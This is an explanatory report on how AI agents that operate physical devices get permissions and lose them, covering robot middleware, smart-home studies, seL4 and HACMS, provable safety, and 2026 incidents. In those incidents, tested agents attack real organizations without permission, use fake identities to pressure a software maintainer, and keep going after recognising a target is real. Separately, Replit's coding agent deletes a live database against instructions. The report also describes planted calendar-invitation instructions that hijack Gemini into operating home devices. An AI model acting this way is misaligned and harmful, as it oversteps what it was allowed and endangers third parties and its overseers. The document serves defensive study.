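Under the proposal, software checks a module's permissions when someone installs it and again when another program calls it. The second check also covers the robot's current state and whether the permissions still apply. If the software checks only at the last moment, a robot may start a task it isn't permitted to finish. In the paper's example, a robot fetches a medical instrument and reaches the clinician, but a safety gate blocks the handover because the robot's permission covers only driving along corridors. A check before deployment would have found the missing permission.

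Qin and colleagues tested their checker on bugs that others had documented in real robot software. It predicted 10 of 32 integration bugs in one collection and 10 of 16 in another, with no false alarms on a control set. However, neither collection contained a documented case in which modules failed together because of a permission, so these results don't test the permission fields, which the paper calls "forward-looking". The prototype also relies on developers to describe their modules truthfully.

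A robot that learns poses a further problem, because its permissions may have been set before it acquired some of its skills. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governable Individuals*, give the example of a robot that learns to grip more gently near a flexible glass shelf. That is harmless, but if the robot's software generalizes the lesson into "override grip limits when uncertain", the robot has in effect given itself a new permission. They propose letting a robot learn freely within fixed limits that only its operator can widen, by signing the change. A monitor would judge each action by its effect, regardless of how the robot's software labels it. This requires a program that can reliably determine an action's effects, which they acknowledge is an open problem. They have tested their own effect-tracing program only in a software testbed.

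### What robot middleware can enforce

Many robots run on ROS 2, version 2 of the Robot Operating System. Despite its name, it is largely middleware, software that carries messages between a robot's programs. A program publishes messages on a named channel, or topic, and other programs subscribe to it. For example, the navigation program might publish speeds on a topic named "/cmd_vel", and the wheel controller would subscribe to it and turn the wheels.

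SROS2 adds access control to this system. It enforces permissions to publish and subscribe, according to Qin and colleagues. A policy could allow the navigation program, but not the camera program, to publish on "/cmd_vel". If an attacker took over the camera program and tried to drive the robot, the middleware would block the commands.

But permission to publish on a topic covers every message the program sends there. If the navigation program may request a speed of 0.2 m/s, it may also request 1.5 m/s. A rule about topics can't express a limit on force, a forbidden room, a distance from people or a condition on the robot's current state, because these depend on the content of the message or on the robot's surroundings.

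A designer can work around this by adding a small program called a limiter. The navigation program is allowed to publish only on a topic for requested speeds. The limiter reads each request, checks it against the robot's position and the nearest person, reduces the speed if necessary, and publishes the result on "/cmd_vel". SROS2 can ensure that only the limiter publishes there. The physical limits are in the limiter's code, which someone still has to write and test.

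Other designs give the agent a description of each device's limits. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic released a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard for laboratories and factories, not homes. Forlini (2026) describes it in Fortune as the company's first move into physical AI. Each device gets a driver that offers simple commands such as "read temperature" and "set temperature". The driver also produces a reference file listing what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply.

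Such a file can help a well-behaved agent avoid forbidden commands, but a hijacked agent can ignore it, so the driver has to refuse them. The model's own judgement is also not something to rely on, since Anthropic acknowledges that its model Claude has limited physical reasoning and still needs expert oversight. When protein samples foamed during tests at the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to guide Claude to recognize that the fault was physical and not a software bug.

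### Excess permissions in the SmartThings study

Household devices had excess permissions long before language models could operate them. In *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (2016), Fernandes, Jung and Prakash studied SmartThings, a Samsung-owned platform where outside developers could publish apps for locks, alarms and other devices. They analysed the source code of 499 apps and 132 device handlers, the programs through which apps communicate with physical devices.

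SmartThings grouped a device's commands and readings into bundles. It called these "capabilities", though they were labels for types of access and not unforgeable references. The researchers found two kinds of excess:

- 55% of the apps didn't use all the rights in the bundles they had requested.
- 42% received bundles they had neither explicitly requested nor used.

SmartThings gave apps more access than they needed for two reasons. First, its permission bundles were too coarse. The lock bundle included both locking and unlocking, so an app that only locked the doors at night could also unlock them. Second, SmartThings granted access to whole devices. If a user chose a door lock for an app that monitored batteries, the app could also use the lock's other functions. In many cases, developers could not have avoided this excess access. Sixty-eight apps already used it to provide extra features,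 so a stricter platform would have broken them.

Excess permission isn't harmful in itself, but the researchers also built working attacks. In one, they exploited an existing app to add a secret entry code to a door lock, although the app had never requested permission to manage codes. In another, an app presented as a battery monitor read the entry codes as a user programmed them into a lock and sent them out by text message. Revoking either app's access afterwards would not have changed the codes.

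According to SecurityWeek, SmartThings took steps to address the flaws but played down the risk. The percentages apply to the 2016 platform, but agents face the same problem wherever a service offers only broad permissions.

### The Gemini demonstration

Researchers have demonstrated an attack similar to the hostile calendar invitation in the household example on a commercial product. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, planted instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, then asked Google's Gemini assistants ordinary questions about that material. In some of the 14 attack scenarios they demonstrated, the assistant disclosed private information or deleted calendar events, and in others it operated household devices, including windows, a boiler and lights. Android Authority reports that after Gemini had read the planted text, a simple reply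 from the user, such as thanks, could trigger an action in the home.

The researchers used only their own accounts, so the attacks had real effects but only in their own surroundings. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. On their safety scale, switching off the lights counts as moderate and opening a window as severe, because a burglar could then climb in. The ratings combine judgements about factors such as damage, expertise and preparation time, and don't measure how often an attack would succeed.

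Nassi and colleagues reported the problem to Google on 22 February 2025. Google responded with additional user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers to detect planted instructions. It called the attack techniques "theoretical", which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' video recordings of all 14 scenarios. Nassi and colleagues estimated that such defences could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. That is plausible, but it depends partly on users reading the confirmations and on classifiers that attackers will try to evade.

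A narrower permission would have helped here, as it does against the household agent's hostile invitation. If the assistant could open a window only after the user asked it to, it could not have opened one during a conversation about the week's meetings.

### Tests of smart-home agents in 2026

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, tested agents with Home Assistant, open-source software for controlling household devices. They first gave six models 250 written requests that each involved several devices and mixed valid instructions with invalid ones. They compared the commands each model proposed with the correct ones, using a standard measure called the F1 score. If $P$ is the share of proposed commands that were correct and $R$ is the share of required commands that the model proposed, then

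$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

The best setup scored 89.9% and the worst 27.7%. On 25 written scenarios about failures, such as power cuts, conflicting sensor readings and threats to life, no setup scored above 48.6%. The F1 score counts a wrong command to a lamp the same as a wrong command to a lock, so even a high score doesn't show that an agent can safely control a lock.

The researchers then connected agents to a live Home Assistant system with dummy devices and real ones, such as a smart light. They deliberately left out critical devices. The agents switched lights on and off and wrote working automations. Each agent had a temporary token that an authorized user could revoke from the settings page, but Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez do not report testing revocation.

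The researchers did test the token's limits by asking an agent to reach restricted parts of the system. The agent tried to obtain the information with the tools it had, and failed. This is a useful result, though they don't report the number of attempts. The token also granted fairly broad access. The researchers rejected Home Assistant's narrower interface for language models because it excluded administrative tasks.

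*PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the earlier problem of how an agent decides whether anyone has given it a command at all. The agent may overhear a television character say "turn off the lights", or two people discuss calling a friend. The researchers acted out and recorded 19 scenes with a real smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. Two were still images used to ask whether a room was occupied. For each of the other 17, a model had to choose whether to carry out a proposed action, block it or ask the user. The models judged recordings and did not operate any devices.

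| | Acted when it shouldn't have (14 scenes) | Acted when it should have (3 scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional detectors | 14 | 3 |
| Nine setups with language models | 0 to 4 | 0 in eight setups, 1 in the other |

The first row is idealized, because the researchers recorded what a detector such as a wake-word trigger would do and did not run one. The language models took far fewer unwanted actions, but mainly because they rarely acted. One setup blocked everything and still had the highest accuracy, 82.4%, because blocking was correct in 14 of the 17 scenes.

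One of the three scenes that required action showed a real fall, and all nine setups with language models failed to raise the alarm. With so few scenes, the percentages are a weak guide to performance in other homes, but the missed fall illustrates that refusing to act, which is usually safe for a door lock, can be dangerous for an emergency alert. A household might reasonably let almost any device raise an alarm and make that permission hard to withdraw.

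The studies of homes differ greatly in how close they came to a consequential physical action:

| Study | Devices | Did the software under test operate them? | Critical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | Real, including a door lock | Yes, through apps | Included |
| Nassi and colleagues | Real, including windows, a boiler and lights | Yes | Windows and boiler |
| Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez | Dummy devices and some real ones | Yes | Left out |
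| Zhang and colleagues | Real ones in recordings | No | None operated |

Zhu and Cai (2026) reach a similar judgement about robots and automated laboratories in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, their review of work up to the end of August 2026. They conclude that experiments have shown such systems to be feasible under limited conditions, but have not shown them to be reliable without supervision in the open world.

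### Withdrawing permission from a moving machine

None of these studies reports what happened when someone withdrew a permission while a device was moving. The arithmetic below gives an idea of the difficulty, using illustrative numbers that don't come from tests of a particular robot.

Suppose the household robot is moving at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, when the householder withdraws its permission. If the robot has just received a token that lasts 30 seconds, and nothing checks for withdrawal before the token expires, it can travel another

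$$1.5 \times 30 = 45 \text{ m},$$

which is longer than most homes. If $v$ is the robot's speed, $t$ the longest delay before it starts to brake and $a$ its deceleration, the total distance it covers is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With a check every 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the robot stops in

$$d = 1.5 \times 0.1 + \frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 2} \approx 0.7 \text{ m}.$$

More frequent checks would help very little. Even if the robot began to brake the instant permission was withdrawn, it would need 0.56 m to stop. Braking harder would shorten this distance but might tip over the robot or its load. Lowering the speed is more effective, because halving it cuts the braking distance to a quarter.

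Speed and distance from people therefore have to be set together. Suppose the robot must be able to stop before it touches somebody who appears half a metre in front of it. With the same check and brakes, its speed must satisfy

$$0.1v + \frac{v^2}{4} \le 0.5,$$

which gives a maximum of about 1.2 m/s if the person stands still. If the person is walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s and doesn't stop, the maximum falls to about 0.37 m/s.

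These calculations assume that the wheel controller receives notice of the withdrawal. An agent may instead send one command, "go to the kitchen", and leave the controller to drive there. Revoking the agent's token then doesn't stop the journey, just as it doesn't cancel a job already waiting in the lock maker's queue. Similarly, the Model Hardware Standard lets an agent script long or fast operations, which the devices then carry out without further decisions by the model. A laboratory that uses such scripts needs a way to stop them as well as the agent.

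### Stopping in a safe state

Stopping at once can also be dangerous. A robot may be on a staircase, supporting someone who is getting out of a chair, or holding a pan of hot oil. If withdrawing permission cuts power to its motors, an arm without brakes will drop what it is holding. Cold can also damage the house if the agent's permission ends in winter while the boiler is off.

A designer can avoid this by separating permission to continue the task from permission to end it safely. After a withdrawal, the monitor refuses every new command from the agent. A simple controller, which the agent can't change, keeps only the rights it needs to bring the device to a safe state. What counts as safe depends on the device:

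| Device | A suitable state after withdrawal | A worse choice |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | Hold a minimum temperature | Stay off in freezing weather |
| Front door | Bolt once shut; always open from inside | Extend the bolt while the door is open |
| Wheeled robot in a hall | Brake and hold position | Coast without power |
| Robot arm with a hot pan | Hold still until a person takes over or approves a place to put it down | Release the grip |

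ECM contracts include fields for a safe-stop action, a state to return to, rules for retrying, and conditions for handing control to a person, a supervising program or an emergency stop. The sample navigation module lists "brake_and_hold" as its safe stop and the last safe waypoint as the place to return to.

These two options need different permissions. Braking requires no new movement through the house, but returning to a waypoint may take the robot through several rooms after the householder has withdrawn its permission to enter them. Whoever writes the permission has to decide in advance whether to allow that.

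Modules can also be designed to recover from failure in conflicting ways. Qin and colleagues describe a grasping module that grips harder after a failure, alongside a navigation module designed on the assumption that the robot will retreat. A check before deployment may miss such conflicts. Their checker predicted neither of the two recovery failures in a collection of ROS 2 bugs, because this kind of conflict appears only while the robot is running.

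### Losing the connection

When a robot loses its connection, its controller can't tell whether someone has withdrawn the robot's permission. The usual solution is a permission that the robot has to keep renewing. If the controller receives no renewal within a set time, it brings the robot to a safe state. This only works if the timer and the stopping procedure are on the robot, because an instruction to stop can't reach it over a broken connection.

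A longer time limit causes fewer false stops but lets the robot travel farther before it stops. Suppose the robot should receive a renewal ten times a second and its Wi-Fi loses one message in a thousand. If it stopped after every missed renewal, it would stop about once every 100 seconds. If it stopped only after missing three in a row, and the losses were independent, it would stop falsely about once in three years, but its stopping distance at 1.5 m/s would rise from about 0.7 m to 1.0 m. These numbers are again illustrative, and real Wi-Fi losses tend to come in bursts, so false stops would be more frequent.

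A robot may need to move a short distance before stopping. If it loses its connection in a doorway, it could block the way out during a fire, so its permission might allow it to move up to two metres at low speed to clear the doorway. The courier permission has a simpler rule for the front door, which stays bolted from outside, while people inside can always open it by hand.

### Why an emergency stop needs no permission

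A robot's emergency stop should be exempt from access control because it has to work for whoever is nearest, including a guest or a child with no account on the home system. If the stop button had to contact an authorization server first, an expired token or a failed router could keep the robot moving. The button should therefore act on the motors or their safety controller by a route that doesn't depend on the agent, the network or the system that issues permissions.

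Pressing the button stops the robot but doesn't revoke the agent's token, so a hijacked agent could resume its task as soon as somebody resets the machine. Stopping the robot should therefore be easier than restarting it, just as suspending the agent's access to the front door should be easier than restoring it. Only an authorized person should restart the robot, after checking which permissions and queued commands are still active. Letting anyone press the button allows nuisance stops, but these are usually acceptable for a household robot, provided that stopping leaves it in a safe state.

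A stop button also helps only if somebody is close enough to press it and notices the danger in time. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof that people have effective control. At 1.5 m/s, a robot travels 1.5 m during each second that a person takes to react. Limits on speed, force and distance must therefore work without human help, even if an attacker has taken over the agent or another program on the same computer. The operating system has to keep programs apart under those conditions, and engineers have tested seL4, which was designed to do this, in an unmanned helicopter.

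## Enforcing permissions inside vehicles and other machines

Suppose the household robot's limiter, the small program that caps speeds before they reach the wheels, has no bugs, but the camera software on the same computer has one. An attacker uses that bug to take over the camera software, then makes the robot move too fast by changing the limit in the limiter's memory from 0.5 m/s to 5 m/s, or by bypassing the limiter and writing to the motors directly. A monitor that checks an agent's tool calls has the same weakness, because it is only as secure as the system it runs on.

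That system is mainly the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the memory and devices that each program can use. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, much of it drivers for particular devices, and nearly all of it runs with full access to the machine. A bug in a Wi-Fi driver can therefore expose every other program, including the monitor.

### How seL4 separates programs

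seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to the few functions that other programs can't safely provide for themselves. It has about 10,000 lines of C code. Drivers, file systems and network software run outside it as ordinary programs, so a bug in one of them doesn't give an attacker the kernel's powers.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein et al., 2018) explains that programs on the seL4 kernel can refer to kernel objects, such as regions of memory and message channels, only through capabilities. The kernel keeps the capabilities in its own memory, and a program selects one by its position in a list. A program can't forge a capability, because a made-up position leads only to another capability it already holds or to an error.

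On seL4, the robot's software might have these capabilities:

| Program | Its capabilities |
|---|---|
| Camera | Send messages to the navigation program |
| Navigation | Receive those messages; send requested speeds to the limiter |
| Limiter | Receive requested speeds; send permitted speeds to the wheel driver |
| Wheel driver | Receive permitted speeds; operate the motors |

An attacker who takes over the camera program can send the navigation program false pictures. The attacker can't change the limiter or operate the motors, because the camera program has no capability for either.

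seL4 also records which capabilities derive from which. A program that holds the original can have the kernel delete every copy made from it, which is the kind of built-in revocation that Redell wanted in 1974.

### Capabilities in the processor

seL4 separates whole programs but doesn't control what happens inside one. CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, applies capabilities at that smaller scale.

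In an ordinary C program, a pointer is a number that gives a location in memory. If a bug lets an attacker write past the end of an image, the extra data overwrites whatever the program has stored next to it. On a CHERI processor, a pointer can be a capability, which also records the range of memory it covers and the operations it permits. If the image occupies locations 1000 to 1999, the processor blocks any attempt to write to location 2000 through the image's capability and interrupts the program.

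Each capability in memory has an extra bit, called a tag, that ordinary programs can't set. If a program overwrites a capability with plain data, the processor clears the tag and the result no longer works as a capability. A program can narrow a capability's range or rights but can't widen them, so the hardware enforces attenuation. CHERI also has separate rights for reading data and for reading capabilities. Miller and colleagues based their reply to Boebert on this distinction.

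The tags make one of Redell's rejected ideas more practical. After a program gives up a block of memory, system software can search for tagged capabilities that still refer to the block and delete them. It doesn't need a record of who passed on each copy, because nobody should still have access to the block.

### What the proofs cover and assume

Testing can reveal bugs in a kernel but can't show that none remain. seL4's developers therefore wrote a precise specification and a machine-checked proof that the C code behaves only as the specification allows. For some processors, a further proof covers the compiled machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

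Other proofs concern the separation of programs. Authority confinement means that no program can ever gain more authority than the system's policy allows. If $\Pi(p)$ is the authority that the policy allows program $p$, and $A_t(p)$ is the authority it has at time $t$, then

$$A_t(p) \subseteq \Pi(p) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Integrity means that a program can't change data unless the policy allows it, whatever requests the program makes to the kernel. Confidentiality means that a program can't learn another program's data without permission, although the confidentiality proof doesn't cover some ways of leaking information.

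seL4 enforces whatever policy it is given, even if a developer mistakenly gives the camera program write access to the limiter's memory. Such mistakes are easy to make when writing the configuration by hand, because a system of the size Klein and colleagues describe contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. Their tool, CAmkES, generates the configuration from a description of the components and their connections, along with a proof that the two match. In 2018, the proof that the startup program installs this configuration correctly covered a precise model of the program but not yet its code.

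seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what else has to be true:

- **Hardware.** The processor must work as the proof's model of it predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it.
- **Unverified code.** The proofs don't cover about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors or about 1,200 lines that start the kernel.
- **Direct memory access.** Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor. A hijacked driver could tell such a device to overwrite the kernel, so developers have to verify the driver or restrict the device in some other way.
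- **Timing.** The confidentiality proof doesn't cover what one program can learn from how long its own operations take. Two programs that share a processor's cache, for example, can slow each other down in ways that reveal what they are doing.

The integrity proof doesn't depend on the assumption about timing, so a timing leak wouldn't let the camera program change the limiter. But the leak might reveal a secret key that an attacker could use to send the robot commands that look legitimate.

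The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the developers completed that proof in 2009. Over the same period, people have found defects in every class of unverified kernel code, and in configurations the proofs don't cover, such as those for several processor cores or for Intel's virtualization features. This is the project's own account, but it fits what one would expect if the proofs work. Knowing that a product runs on seL4 is therefore not enough to judge its security. A buyer also needs to know which processor and configuration it uses and which proofs apply to them.

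### Attacks on a quadcopter and a helicopter

The best-known test of this kind of separation in vehicles is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the programme began by giving professional security testers six weeks of unrestricted access to each vehicle, including its documentation and source code. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

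The testers also attacked Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the testers broke in within an hour. Klein and colleagues report that the testers could have crashed the helicopter or diverted it to any location.

The helicopter had two main computers. One handled the flying, and the other, the mission computer, handled the radio link, the route and the camera. Boeing's engineers did most of the work of redesigning it, starting with the mission computer:

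1. They ran its existing software unchanged in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on top of seL4. This added no security by itself.
2. They split the software into separate partitions with narrow channels between them.
3. They rewrote the critical parts, including those that authenticate commands and manage the route, in a language that rules out common memory errors. The camera software stayed on Linux in its own partition, where they expected it to have security holes.

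After the redesign, the testers again received the source code and documentation. In a later round, the engineers also gave them full control of the helicopter's camera partition to simulate a first break-in.

| Vehicle | Before the redesign | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Testers took control in flight | No break-in after six weeks of wireless attacks |
| Helicopter | Testers broke in within an hour and could crash or divert it | Testers could not get out of the camera partition |

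In February 2017 the team repeated the test in flight, with a safety pilot on board. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) describes one of the attacks. The testers had built a device that imitated a keyboard, and someone plugged it into the helicopter's USB port for recording data. With the old software, the device could command the camera to fold away, which ended the mission, but the new software confined the attack to the data recorder's partition.

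A demonstration two months later compared an insecure version of the quadcopter with the redesigned one. In both, the attackers began inside the camera's virtual machine. On the insecure version, they reached memory outside the virtual machine, replaced the encryption keys for the radio link, and landed the quadcopter in "hostile territory". On the redesigned version, they found only blank memory. They then started a program that copied itself until the virtual machine crashed. The camera stopped working, but the operator kept flying the quadcopter and restarted the camera software within seconds.

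These results are strong because the testers knew the design in detail and, in later rounds, started from inside the vehicle. Cofer and colleagues report that the testers found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the redesigned parts of either aircraft. But the trials excluded attacks on hardware, and the designers accepted that anyone could jam the radio link. The people who describe the results also built or funded the systems.

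DARPA's *HACMS* overstates the evidence when it says that the testers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in the helicopter's camera partition. In their 2018 article, Klein and colleagues list current proofs for certain Arm processors, but the helicopter's mission computer had an Intel one. They also say that the tools don't yet provide an overall proof of a system's security. The flight computer ran an unverified commercial operating system, which the designers considered acceptable because the mission computer shielded it from outside contact. The testers' failure to escape is good evidence, but not proof, that the separation worked.

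DARPA says it has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. It also invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack the quadcopter, an event covered in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. DARPA reports that nobody succeeded but doesn't say how many people tried or for how long, so the result adds little to the evidence from the six-week tests.

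### Harmful commands from a program that may fly

None of these vehicles ran a language-model agent. The helicopter followed routes and other commands from a ground station, and its untrusted software ran the camera and recorded data.

A designer could put an agent in a partition like the camera's, and seL4 would then stop a hijacked agent from reaching the encryption keys and the limiter. But an agent that flies the helicopter, unlike the camera program, must be able to send flight commands, and the kernel delivers them without checking whether they are sensible.

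The HACMS designers chose this deliberately. Cofer and colleagues assume that an authorized user may issue any command, including one that destroys the aircraft, because it would be a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate user of a military aircraft may do. The helicopter did enforce permission levels for its ground stations. For example, a station with level 3 could control the camera but needed level 4 to set the route. An agent with level 4 could still set a route into a hillside, and its commands would pass the identity and level checks.

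A second attack in the helicopter's flight test shows that separating even the camera software from the rest of the system may not be enough. In one mode, the helicopter circles whatever point the camera is looking at, so the flight software has to accept coordinates from the camera's partition. Boeing altered the camera software to report a point outside the permitted area. seL4 couldn't block this message because the camera program was allowed to send it.

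The defence was a geo-fence, a rectangle that the helicopter must not leave. The software rejected any uploaded route that crossed the boundary. During flight, the software also checked the helicopter's position and speed, and made it hover or circle inside the boundary if it was about to cross. Cofer and colleagues report that the redesigned software defeated this attack too. seL4 kept the compromised camera software from switching off the geo-fence.

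*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) extends this combination to a wider range of commands. The paper studies MAVLink, a common language for controlling drones, and attacks that use only valid commands from an authorized ground station. In one attack, the attacker opens a drone's parachute while the drone is climbing. According to the documentation for ArduPilot, a widely used flight program, the drone must not be gaining altitude when the parachute opens, but earlier researchers had shown that the software didn't enforce this.

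Another attack uses settings that are each within their limits. In the flight program PX4, a drone can normally tilt forwards or backwards at up to 220 degrees per second, but a ground station can raise this maximum to 1,800. Researchers found that when two other settings were high, a maximum of 221 was enough to cause a crash. A monitor that checks each setting separately would allow all three, so the rule has to cover the combination.

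Amorim and colleagues use a monitor called DATUM to check the order and values of commands. On an ordinary drone, an attacker who took over the network software could bypass DATUM by sending commands straight to the flight software. In their design, seL4 keeps the network software in a separate partition, and that software's messages must pass through DATUM. They built this for simulated drones, so it is less well tested than the HACMS vehicles, but it checks the commands that HACMS deliberately let through. Someone must still write a rule for each dangerous command or combination.

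### Devices that act only on proof

A more ambitious idea is to require anyone requesting an action to prove that it is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose describing physical and digital systems precisely enough to define which actions they may take. Even an AI system that nobody understands could then be required to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. They argue that this is the only approach that guarantees control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above human level.

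Applied to the household robot, the proposal might work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives the wheel controller a condition, such as "the robot can always stop within 0.5 m", and a mathematical model of how the robot moves.
2. The agent proposes driving to the kitchen at 1 m/s and attaches a proof that the condition will hold throughout the journey.
3. A small program in the wheel controller checks every step of the proof.
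4. If the proof is valid, the robot moves. If it is missing or contains an error, the robot stays where it is.

The agent doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a false proof fails the check. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is easy for a computer, so the checker can be small enough for people to verify. For a simple condition, such as whether it is before 14:15, an ordinary monitor can check the clock without a proof. Proofs become useful when a condition covers too many possible futures for the device to examine in time, such as every path the robot might take around moving furniture.

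The main dispute is about the model in step 1. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Dickson argues that even with such rules, it would be hard to obtain data about the starting conditions that is accurate enough to derive strong guarantees about the real world.

The robot shows how this can matter. Suppose the proof assumes the same delay and brakes as the earlier stopping calculation, 0.1 seconds and 2 m/s². From 1 m/s, the robot then stops within 0.35 m, which satisfies the condition. On a wet kitchen floor, where it can slow at only 1 m/s², the distance is

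$$1 \times 0.1 + \frac{1^2}{2 \times 1} = 0.6 \text{ m}.$$

The proof is valid and the checker correctly accepted it, but the robot can still hit somebody half a metre away. seL4's developers likewise say that their own proofs always rest on some assumptions about the physical world, which people have to test by other means.

Supporters of provable safety accept some of the practical difficulties, but reply that strong guarantees are needed more as attackers become more powerful, and that AI is getting better at mathematics. Tegmark and Omohundro expect automated theorem proving to make provably safe systems increasingly routine to build. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small example in which software extracted the method a neural network had learned for adding numbers, rewrote it as an ordinary program, and proved that the program works for all numbers.

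That is an impressive way to turn an opaque system into one that people can check, but it relies on an exact definition, which addition has and a kitchen floor lacks. Better theorem provers would make proofs easier to find, but they wouldn't help the robot detect spilled water.

Dickson's objection is therefore strongest against broad promises, such as a proof that a robot will never injure anyone, and weaker against narrow conditions with a generous margin. A manufacturer could assume the worst braking measured on wet floors, lower the speed to match and add a sensor that detects slipping. A door lock could require proof that the courier firm had signed a request for this address and time, which involves almost no physics.

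Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, takes a similar middle position: he supports formal verification as one approach among several, but thinks that many papers substantially over-claim. The HACMS results fit this view. The engineers used proofs where they could state exactly what they wanted, such as which program may write to which memory, and relied on flight tests, a geo-fence and a safety pilot for much of the rest.

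DATUM takes a modest step towards the proposal. Its rules are written in a language linked to a theorem prover, so developers can prove properties of the rules before a drone flies. However, the ground station doesn't have to prove anything about the commands it sends.

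## What incidents with deployed and tested agents show

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in their tests had attacked computer systems without the owners' permission, unlike the people who attacked the quadcopter and the helicopter, who had permission. Most of these agents were taking tests of hacking skill, but one was researching medical spending.

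OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest case. Anthropic gives its own account in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), as does AISI in its *Incident Report*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of a breach of an Australian government website, drawn from emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament.

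| Case | What the agents had permission to do | What they reached | Reported harm | Would a narrower or revocable permission have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Attack a simulated network, with open internet access for downloading tools | Real people and a public software project | None found | Probably. Access limited to downloads would have ruled out contacting people |
| Anthropic, from April 2026 | Attack fictional companies in a simulation | Systems of three real organizations | Loss of credentials; access to several hundred database records | Yes. An enforced block on internet access would have contained the agents |
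| Services Australia, June 2026 | Research medical spending | Non-public files on a statistics website | No evidence of access to personal data | Only if it limited the kinds of request as well as the sites |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Take hacking tests, mostly without internet access | Dozens of Hugging Face servers and an OpenAI research cluster | Loss of credentials and limited private data | Partly. The agents already had no permission to do this |

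The last column is a judgement, since nobody has rerun these cases under different permissions.

### Grants wider than the task

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving a test system. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, then examined the 122 runs it had carried out with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

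AISI had given these agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and this access also let them send messages and create accounts. None of them had escaped from its test environment. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It already used finer network controls in its other evaluations.

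| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rates of misbehavior in AISI's tests, 8% of runs overall and 21% for Mythos 5, can't be assumed to hold under other conditions. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened, and it hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task by permitted means, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

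The runs weren't independent either. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left on the internet. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

An overly broad permission can also cause damage without contact with outsiders. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database after he told it to make no changes. He later recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. Lemkin's instruction was only text in the model's context. A permission limited to a development copy would have prevented the deletion regardless of how the model responded to the instruction.

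### A limit that existed only in the prompt

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. By 30 July it had identified six in which a Claude model broke into the systems of real organizations. Four of the six affected the same organization.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment. Nothing outside the models enforced the limit, and neither company was monitoring the logs in real time. The models had been through their normal safety training, but their usual classifiers and misuse monitoring were off. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour.

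The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and continued anyway. It extracted credentials and gained access to a database of live records.
- Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its code would be a real attack if the internet connection was real. It then decided that it must be in a simulation. Fifteen outside systems ran the code, including one at a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further.
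- An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but by then it had already broken into a company's application.

Anthropic sees a possible sign that newer models behave better, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The incidents do show why a model's judgement is a poor substitute for a network block, since even the model that made the right decision made it too late to prevent the break-in. Anthropic suggests that a prompt stating which systems were in scope might have kept the models off the internet. That seems plausible for a model that is confused, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognizing that its target was real.

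### Access that nobody had granted

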